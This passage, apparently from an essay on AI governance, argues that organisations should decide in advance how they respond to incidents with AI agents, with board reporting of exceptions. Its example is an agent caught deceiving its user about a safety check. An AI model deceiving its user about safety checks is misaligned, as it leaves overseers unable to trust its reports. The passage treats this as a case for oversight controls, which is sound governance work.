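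The reply is therefore weakest for incidents that outsiders never hear about. An organisation can make inaction harder by deciding beforehand what each kind of finding will trigger. For example, it could require that an agent caught deceiving its user about a safety check loses access to live systems until someone outside the project approves its return. The board should receive a report of every exception and who granted it. If managers won't accept any such rule, the organisation would do better to spend the investigators' $48,000 on limiting what its agents can access.
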